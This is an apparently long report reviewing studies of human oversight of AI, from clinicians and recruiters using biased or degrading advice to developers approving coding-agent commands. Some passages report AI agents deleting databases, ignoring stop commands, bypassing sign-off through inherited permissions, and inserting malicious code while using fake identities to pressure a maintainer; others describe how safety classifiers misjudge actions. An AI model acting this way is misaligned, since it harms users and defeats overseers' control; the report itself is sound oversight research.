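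Only 12.5 percent of participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5 percent said they had noticed. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants who realised this could have scored 100 percent on that block by reversing each one.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Among those who answered first, confidence in their own initial answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI, although those answers had not become less accurate. A doctor who believes that a system is 96 percent accurate, and who keeps disagreeing with it, has some reason to conclude that she is the one making mistakes. If participants reasoned this way, the published accuracy figure may have done more harm than the order in which they saw the answers. The study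 can't confirm this, because everyone received the same figure.

The setting was also artificial. Participants had headphones and a laptop but no patient, and real systems seldom decline from 90 percent accuracy to zero within 40 cases. A slower decline might be even harder to notice. But a doctor in a clinic would have other evidence, such as the patient's symptoms, and might hear from colleagues that the tool was making errors.

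### Losing the skill to check

According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness deteriorate, so the operator is least prepared when intervention matters most. A caseworker who has calculated a thousand incomes by hand can often tell at a glance that a figure is wrong. If software does the next ten thousand calculations, she gets less practice, and her successor may never learn to do them.

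The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4 percent of the time before the system was introduced and 22.4 percent of the time afterwards.

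The study looked at real clinical work, but it was observational, so the drop could partly reflect a change in the patients or the workload. It also measured how well doctors search without AI, which is related to, but not the same as, how well they would catch an AI's mistakes.

Vigilance may decline sooner than skill. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports experiments in which people came to rely more over time on AI assistance that gave direct answers than on assistance designed to support their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The ten correct ratings before the first wrong one in Dratsch and colleagues' study may have had a similar effect.

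Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that employers should counteract these effects with training, rotation and practice. Much of the research they draw on concerns thinking in general, such as studies of essay writing with a chatbot, rather than the review of AI outputs. Schlicker and colleagues found that having doctors form their own view first did not improve accuracy, but they suggest it might preserve diagnostic skills over the years, though it would take extra time. Their experiment used 40 recordings and could not detect such a long-term benefit.

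### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

An error can also be a pattern, such as a tendency to rank women below equally good men. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the European Commission experiment that the EDPS cites, which tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany would correct an AI that discriminated.

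The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict how well each applicant did from facts such as age, education and income. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

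Each professional then made twelve choices between two applicants and was paid according to how well one of the chosen applicants had performed. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair one and a third had a generic one. Those with the generic AI read that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the professionals with the fair AI followed theirs.

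The professionals didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and those who had an AI earned no more than those who didn't. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

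The AI still influenced whom they chose:

| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | Favoured neither | Favoured Germans, as without AI |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The fair AI removed a bias against men but not the bias against Italians, and the generic AI replaced a bias against men with one against women. Compliance was low, but advice that people usually ignore can still tip close decisions, and if it always leans the same way, the effect shows up in the totals. An employer who reviewed individual decisions would often see staff overruling the AI and might wrongly conclude that its bias was harmless.

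The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices. Those who said they preferred Germans, for example, were more likely to choose them. These preferences had about as much influence with an AI as without one, which is mildly reassuring because the researchers had worried that even a fair AI might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely.

The participants did this kind of work for a living, but the task was artificial because it involved hiring people solely for their speed at sums, with only a few euros at stake. Real employers also have policies on discrimination, which might reduce it or make it worse. In interviews with 13 of the participants, the researchers found that professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their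 decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination, and recommends that organisations monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also follow an AI selectively, accepting its advice when it fits what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) call this selective adherence in *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making*. In their experiment with 904 people in the Netherlands, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about someone when it matched a stereotype about that person's ethnic group, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

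Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found selective adherence, the tendency to follow an algorithm's advice when it suits one's prejudices, among members of the public in a hypothetical case, but not when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. They suggest that recent news of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made officials more careful. This is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group from before the scandal. The tendency may depend on circumstances, and this work does not prove that officials share it. None of the three experiments in the series found that people trusted an algorithm more than a human expert.

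There is stronger evidence that officials prefer advice that agrees with their own professional judgement (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, *"Just like I thought"*, 2023). An experienced official has good reason to be suspicious of a recommendation that looks wrong, so this preference isn't necessarily a bias. But it means that a reviewer is least likely to catch the errors she would have made herself. An AI trained on the same office's past decisions may make many of those errors.

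### Deferring too much and overriding too much

The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study deferred to advice they should have rejected, while the recruiters and bankers often rejected advice that would have earned them money. Making reviewers stricter or more lenient tends to reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

Both failures occurred in the heart-sound experiment. In the first block, the AI was right 90 percent of the time and the participants only 81 percent, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In the later blocks, ignoring the AI would have improved their results. Participants needed to adjust their trust as the experiment went on, but most did not notice that anything had changed.

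Some experts resist good advice out of long habit. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested AI assistance in diagnosing a narrowed heart valve. One of the five cardiologists had low accuracy without the AI and did no better with it. With the AI's help, the other four detected 5.5 percentage points more of the severe cases and read the scans faster. The researchers separated out the resistant cardiologist only after seeing the results, so the example is suggestive but doesn't show how common such resistance is.

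*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This shortfall was largest in tasks that involved making a decision, which is what reviewers do, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. Adding the AI tended to help when people outperformed it, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to reduce accuracy.

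These averages come mostly from experiments in which the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision on every case. They are weaker evidence about arrangements in which people see only the cases an AI is unsure about, or have information the AI lacks. Few of the experiments resemble a job in which someone reviews the same system for years.

Whether a result counts as successful oversight also depends on the standard. Schlicker and colleagues propose two. The first requires the person and the AI together to do better than the AI alone, and the second requires them to do at least as well as the person alone. Participants failed the first standard in the first block of the experiment. In the other three blocks, they met the first but failed the second. A hospital that wants the most accurate diagnoses would care about the first standard whenever its AI is working well, while one that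 relies on doctors as a safety net would care more about the second. If that standard isn't met when the AI breaks down, patients would be better off with doctors who had never seen its advice.

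## How well do people oversee AI agents that take actions?

The doctors and recruiters in those experiments judged one recommendation at a time, and nothing happened until they decided. An AI agent runs commands, edits files and visits websites, often dozens of times in a row, and many of its actions make sense only in light of earlier ones. Most of the evidence on how people oversee agents comes from programming, which is also where agents do the most work. Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026.

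### Volume, speed and hidden steps

Following everything an agent does would take a lot of reading. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each user prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100, along with 2,400 words of output. A typical session had about four prompts, so it contained roughly 40 actions and 9,600 words, which would take 40 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it, and they would learn of the other 80 percent only by reading the output.

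An agent can also act faster than anyone can react. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that was doing a routine job in a test area when it deleted a company's live database and the backups in about nine seconds.

Some effects of an agent's actions don't appear in the finished work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code the agent hands over. A programmer could read every line of that code without discovering either problem.

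The overseer is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. Every pause delays her, and she may have given the job to an agent because she couldn't do it herself.

These difficulties are greatest on long, complicated tasks, where people are also less involved. On the simplest tasks in Anthropic's data, 87 percent of agents' actions had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

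### One dangerous command among many requests

The largest test of whether people catch an agent's dangerous actions is a study Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

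The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
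| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or the tester could veto a command, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 percent. That is only six more than the classifier would have stopped alone. The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed, presumably because the commands that got past the classifier looked more innocent to people too.

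Even that small gain exists only if nobody can overrule the classifier. In auto mode, Claude sometimes asks the user to authorise an action that the classifier has blocked. If users approved these requests as readily as the testers did, users and the classifier together would stop fewer commands than the classifier alone.

A classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so tests must also measure how many ordinary actions it blocks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its classifier blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff. But it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In most of those misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed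 to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

### Approval fatigue

The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, the decline in attention from answering many permission requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with.

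Fatigue also can't be the main reason for the low detection rate, because testers who had barely started still missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. If everyone had kept catching 17 percent, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143.

Many users avoid some or all permission requests. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets Claude run certain shell commands without asking. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules for running code through a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Some of those users may have been working in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can do little harm, but probably not all of them were.

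*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of permission requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information. For instance, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains.

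Most approval requests contain little useful information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and a few products ask only whether to allow "this action", without describing it. Better displays might help, but even an attentive user can't judge a script without seeing its contents.

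### What a 97 percent approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. That may be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully users review requests.

A reviewer's approval rate alone does not show how well they catch dangerous requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them dangerous. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 30 approves 97 percent, and so does one who rejects 30 at random and catches, on average, about one dangerous request. In general, if a share e of requests is dangerous, and a reviewer rejects a share h of the dangerous requests and a share f of the safe ones, the rejection rate is e × h + (1 − e) × f. Many combinations of h and f give a rate of 3 percent.

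The approval rate limits how many dangerous requests a user could have caught. If 100 of the 1,000 requests were dangerous, someone who rejected only 30 could have caught at most 30 percent of them. But dangerous requests are probably much rarer than that, in which case good oversight would also produce a high approval rate. Measuring what users catch requires planting errors, so the experiment is much more informative than the usage data.

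Users rejected 39 percent of plans, which shows that they are willing to say no, but not that they catch the errors in them.

An approval isn't a reliable sign of what a user wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that permission decisions depended on the risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well people knew the agent, and where the agent was running. People also checked less carefully under time pressure. The researchers therefore advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

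Writing rules in advance doesn't necessarily stop agents from overstepping their tasks. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. Yet when participants set policies beforehand on which consequences to allow, the policies blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having an AI model review it.

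### How far to trust the permission study

With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6 percent is only about two points either way. It is less clear whether people at work would do as badly. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and might have been more careful on their own machines. But they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the planted commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, so subtler ones would presumably have fooled more of them.

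Each tester also faced only one planted command, so the study can't show whether every tester would catch about one dangerous command in seven or one tester in seven would catch nearly all of them. An employer would have to change the job in the first case, but in the second it could do well by finding the vigilant people and giving them the job.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the results supported a change it was making to that product. I would give more weight to a replication in which someone with no stake in the classifier chose the commands. Still, reviewers would have to be more than six times as good as these testers to match the classifier, a gap that ordinary bias in the set-up probably doesn't fully explain.

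Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had an AI model grade sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users had mostly chosen their own mode and may have used auto mode for different kinds of work.

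These findings do not show that a careful person is worse than the classifier. Anthropic had written that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, though the study suggests that few people do.

### Careful about code, careless about commands

Programmers have long reviewed code, but reviewing commands that an agent proposes to run is largely new to them. In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, Wu and colleagues found that 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

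That may be less serious than it sounds, because developers were counted even if they approved only one type of action without close review, and that could be as harmless as letting the agent read a project file. Surprisingly, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because the heaviest users hear about more problems and also answer more approval requests.

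Most respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey said that agents had lightened their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. How much freedom respondents gave an agent depended far more on the individual developer than on the kind of work. The sample isn't representative, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mainly because people had finished too quickly. At least one discarded answer appeared to be AI-generated.

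### Defects that pass the checks

Reviewing finished code should be easier than judging a command, since the reviewer has more to look at and is less rushed. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people review code. They gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained an error that made the automated checks fail, and a comment explained the error. In the last two, it contained a silent defect, an error that causes no visible failure and passes the routine checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

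In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the faulty version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 percent); one result was missing. They readily noticed the visible failures, but this is weak evidence of their vigilance, because they couldn't hand in the work until the checks passed.

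The 39 percent figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants fixed the missing refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three senses of "oversight". Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully a person thinks she has checked the work. Behavioural oversight is what she observably does to check it, such as reading the code, running tests or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether she finds and fixes the defect.

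The three came apart. When participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases. Nearly all of them did some checking of their own, but much of it led nowhere:

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automated checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
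| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test, for a total of 28. The most common failure, in 23 tasks, was using generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five tasks, participants misread evidence that was on the screen.

An organisation that counted clicks would have recorded extra checking in 92 percent of these tasks. It might also have rewarded participants who missed a defect over those who fixed it. Those who fixed it spent almost twice as long on the task (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but they typed nothing for a larger share of that time, probably because they were reading or thinking.

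Participants who were more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This complicates the idea that agents let people produce work beyond their own ability, because those people are the least able to check the work.

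After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked, and in the second round they fixed 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent. They chose better tests and read the results more accurately, though they didn't check more often. Their confidence hardly changed, so it still didn't indicate whether they had succeeded.

Participants seemed to pay closer attention only briefly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so this is weak evidence.

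The tasks were short. Mistakes had no consequences for the participants, and one admitted to putting in less effort for that reason. Real projects are larger, which makes defects harder to find, but the programmers know them better and have to deal with any defects they miss.

### Shortcuts that developers take

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, most with at least seven years of programming experience, about how they supervise agents in their jobs. The developers described four kinds of work: setting limits before the agent starts, planning with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. They put most of their effort into planning and review and rarely watched the agent run. When there was too much code to review, they took shortcuts.

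Some developers judged the work by the plan, and if the plan was good, they assumed the agent had followed it. One said that he looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between. This saves a lot of reading, but another developer had found that agents sometimes stray from the task.

Others relied on tests and assumed that if the code passed, the agent had done the job. Several developers noted that this method is only as good as the tests, and one argued that people should put all their effort into reviewing the tests and treat the code as a black box. The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* show the risk, since they all passed its checks. However, a check with an equal charge and refund would have exposed the billing error at once. The proposal therefore makes sense if somebody actually reviews the tests.

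As a third shortcut, developers skimmed file names, summaries of changes or the agent's stated reasons, looking for anything odd. Skimming can catch a missing file, but it is much less likely to catch a "less than or equal to" sign that should be "less than", which was the fault in the timetable program. The agent's stated reasons can also be confidently wrong, and one developer had found that they were about a tenth of the time.

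Developers trusted AI agents in areas they didn't know. One had to accept an agent's use of an unfamiliar library. Another shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that they "looked legit". A third gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer if they agreed. This comparison helps only if the agents make different mistakes.

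Agents produce too much for anyone to read in full, so developers have to choose what to skip. Dhanorkar and colleagues therefore don't consider these shortcuts lazy. One developer who worked on part of a larger system still read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly what the code did. Developers were more relaxed about prototypes, which seems sensible.

The researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks. Tasks today are longer, so developers have more to review and more reason to take shortcuts.

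### Does experience help?

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a loss of care. Among its own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Since their results improved as they intervened less, they probably weren't neglecting their work.

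These figures describe how people supervise agents and what they get done, but not what share of errors they catch. An experienced user who interrupts in 9 percent of turns could be stopping most of the agent's mistakes or very few of them, and an agent that succeeds more often may need fewer interventions regardless of who supervises it. Of the three kinds of oversight, Anthropic has measured the behavioural kind.

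Knowing the subject appears to help more than knowing the tool. Anthropic found that when a session ran into trouble, people its AI model rated as experts in the task still reached a verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for novices. The comparison accounts for differences in the type and value of the work, but a session counts as a success if tests pass or the user accepts the work, so work with an unnoticed defect could easily count.

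The agent can also do part of the oversight by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. A question gives the user something specific to judge while she can still change the outcome. These rates don't show whether Claude asks at the right moments, and an agent that doesn't realise it is confused won't ask at all.

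### When the person notices too late

Someone who watches an agent instead of approving its actions needs time to stop it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues analysed 695 incidents from two public databases of harm and controversy involving AI. In 242 of them, the system had high autonomy, meaning it took the lead while people delegated, approved or observed. In the rest, people were involved at every step.

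The paper sorts the incidents into 12 overlapping types of failure. One type, "no timely intervention", covers cases in which a failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect. Of the 60 cases of this type, 54 involved high autonomy. They made up 22 percent of the high-autonomy incidents, while the other six made up about 1 percent of the rest.

The analysis shows how interventions fail, but it doesn't show that people usually fail to stop an agent in time. All 60 cases lacked a usable window to intervene by definition. The databases also contain only what journalists and others chose to report, and an agent that somebody stopped in time seldom makes the news.

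Sometimes an agent finishes acting before anyone can respond, as with the database that disappeared in nine seconds. A person watching that agent could have stopped it only in theory. In other cases, there was no checkpoint, as when a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request that looked like routine administration. The log recorded the export only after the data had gone.

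Stop commands can fail too. A director of alignment work at Meta saw an agent start to delete her emails in bulk and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It continued until she got to her computer and shut the agent down there. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Staff at an Australian telecommunications firm had similar trouble with a system that kept sending out technicians by mistake.

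An approval rule may also fail when an agent inherits a person's permissions. At Amazon, a coding agent called Kiro had an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated an environment, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

Most agent actions are much less dangerous. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. For the other 99 percent, a user who notices a mistake late may still be able to undo it. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt people about once in every 125 actions, if the software could identify which actions were irreversible.

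### A malicious change that a reviewer refused

People sometimes stop a persistent agent. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of several AI models. The models had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were deliberately turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the change. The maintainer saw that the code was malicious and refused.

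This reviewer had several advantages over the testers who approved dangerous commands. The project couldn't merge the change until someone approved it, so the reviewer didn't have to stop the agent before it acted. The reviewer hadn't asked for the change and lost nothing by rejecting it. The change also came from strangers, and open-source maintainers have reason to be wary of them. A programmer who has asked an agent for help and wants to finish the work is in a much worse position to be suspicious.

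The institute's own oversight worked less well. The behaviour went on between 25 and 28 July. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the test as it ran, and staff discovered the behaviour only when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. They began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and contained the incident within about an hour.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and it credits human judgement and good security practice with preventing the worst outcomes. It also says that in several cases people's vigilance only narrowly prevented them, and that no technical barrier was in place that would reliably stop a more capable agent. It is now tightening limits on internet access and adding live monitoring that can block an action before it takes effect.

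## Does training people to interpret AI outputs improve oversight?

Employers who worry that their staff miss AI errors often send them on a course, and Article 26 of the AI Act will require trained overseers for high-risk systems. But "training" can mean at least five things. An employer could teach a caseworker who reviews benefit recommendations how AI systems generally work and go wrong, which is usually called AI literacy. It could warn her about automation bias. It could tell her how her software fails, such as by counting one-off insurance payouts as monthly income. It could have her practise on files containing real errors and then tell her which ones she missed. Or it could have her assess some claims each week without the software, so that she doesn't forget how.

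Training might help a reviewer catch more errors, but it might also lead her to reject more correct recommendations. Suppose a course raises the share of wrong recommendations she catches from 60 to 70 percent, and the share of correct ones she rejects from 10 to 20 percent. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, she catches five more errors and rejects 95 more correct recommendations. The course has made her more suspicious, and her office may be worse off. Few studies of training measure both rates.

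### Twenty hours of AI literacy

Some of the most direct evidence on AI literacy comes from a trial with doctors in Pakistan, which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 and reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these errors as subtle but says that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

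Doctors who saw the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw the flawed set scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The first group's top diagnosis was right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.1 percent for the second.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases didn't include one. If these doctors did as well as the others on the three cases with sound recommendations, they scored about 28 points lower on each case with a flawed one. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect was presumably larger among those who did.

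Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much the course helped. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points or 30. But 20 hours of AI literacy training, including practice in critical evaluation, was not enough to keep doctors from losing points.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. If they are right, a misleading note from a senior colleague might have lowered the doctors' scores just as much, and the result shows little about AI in particular. To find out, the researchers would have needed another group of doctors who got the same errors from a person.

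An experiment on a different task gives this reply some support. In Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and then got advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People changed their answers more often for the human when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, but more often for the AI when they described it as still in testing. If doctors handle bad advice poorly whatever its source, a course about AI may be the wrong remedy, though a hospital that gives them ChatGPT still has to deal with the lost points.

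### Do trained doctors use good advice?

Another trial with trained doctors in Pakistan looks much more encouraging. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 58 of 60 doctors finished. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4 percent, compared with 42.6 percent for those who had only conventional resources. The two groups took about the same time per case.

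The researchers concluded that AI education is critically needed. But both groups of doctors had received it, so the difference between them measures the effect of giving trained doctors access to the model, not the effect of the training.

The model alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so these doctors must have either got worse answers out of it or failed to use some of its good ones. They seem to have made too little use of good advice, whereas the trained doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial followed too much bad advice. Teaching doctors only to be wary would help them reject bad advice but could also make them use less of the good advice.

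The doctors in Pakistan gained far more than those in an earlier trial that didn't include an AI course, but the training may not explain the difference. In the earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 doctors. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with a language model scored 76 percent and those without one 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The doctors in Pakistan started from 42.6 percent, which left much more room for improvement.

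The results of Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, fit this explanation. They gave 185 medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, and then a case to diagnose. The students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. Those whose first rankings were worst benefited most.

Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. Students whose accuracy changed reported being influenced more by the chatbot than the other students did, whether it had helped or harmed them. They could tell that the chatbot had changed their minds but apparently not whether it should have, which an overseer needs to be able to judge. Hayden and colleagues did not compare these students with a group that skipped the lecture, so the lecture may still have helped somewhat. They recommend following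 it with practice on cases and teacher-led discussion.

### A little knowledge of AI

A short course might make people defer to AI more. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants' AI background using a two-question quiz, their familiarity with AI from news and friends, and their experience with programming and AI applications. When given AI advice, people with the lowest scores changed their answer 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with middling scores and 16 percent for those with the highest.

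Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Someone who knows nothing about AI may distrust it. After a short introduction, she may be impressed by it but still unable to recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

That is a reasonable worry about short courses, but the experiment didn't test a course. It measured what people already knew, so other differences between the groups could explain the curve. The high end of the curve is also uncertain, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, and the curve shows how much people deferred rather than how often they were misled.

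A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), looked at errors directly. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and about making decisions with it. On the easier aircraft, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time after statistical adjustment, and the public about 18 percent.

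The cadets accepted half as many errors as the public without rejecting more correct advice. In the rounds that the researchers counted, they turned down correct advice 44.4 percent of the time, compared with 45.1 percent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77 percent right in the practice rounds, while the public got 52 percent, about the same as guessing. A difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but West Point also selects its cadets carefully, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The researchers had also surveyed the public in 2022, three years before the cadets, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

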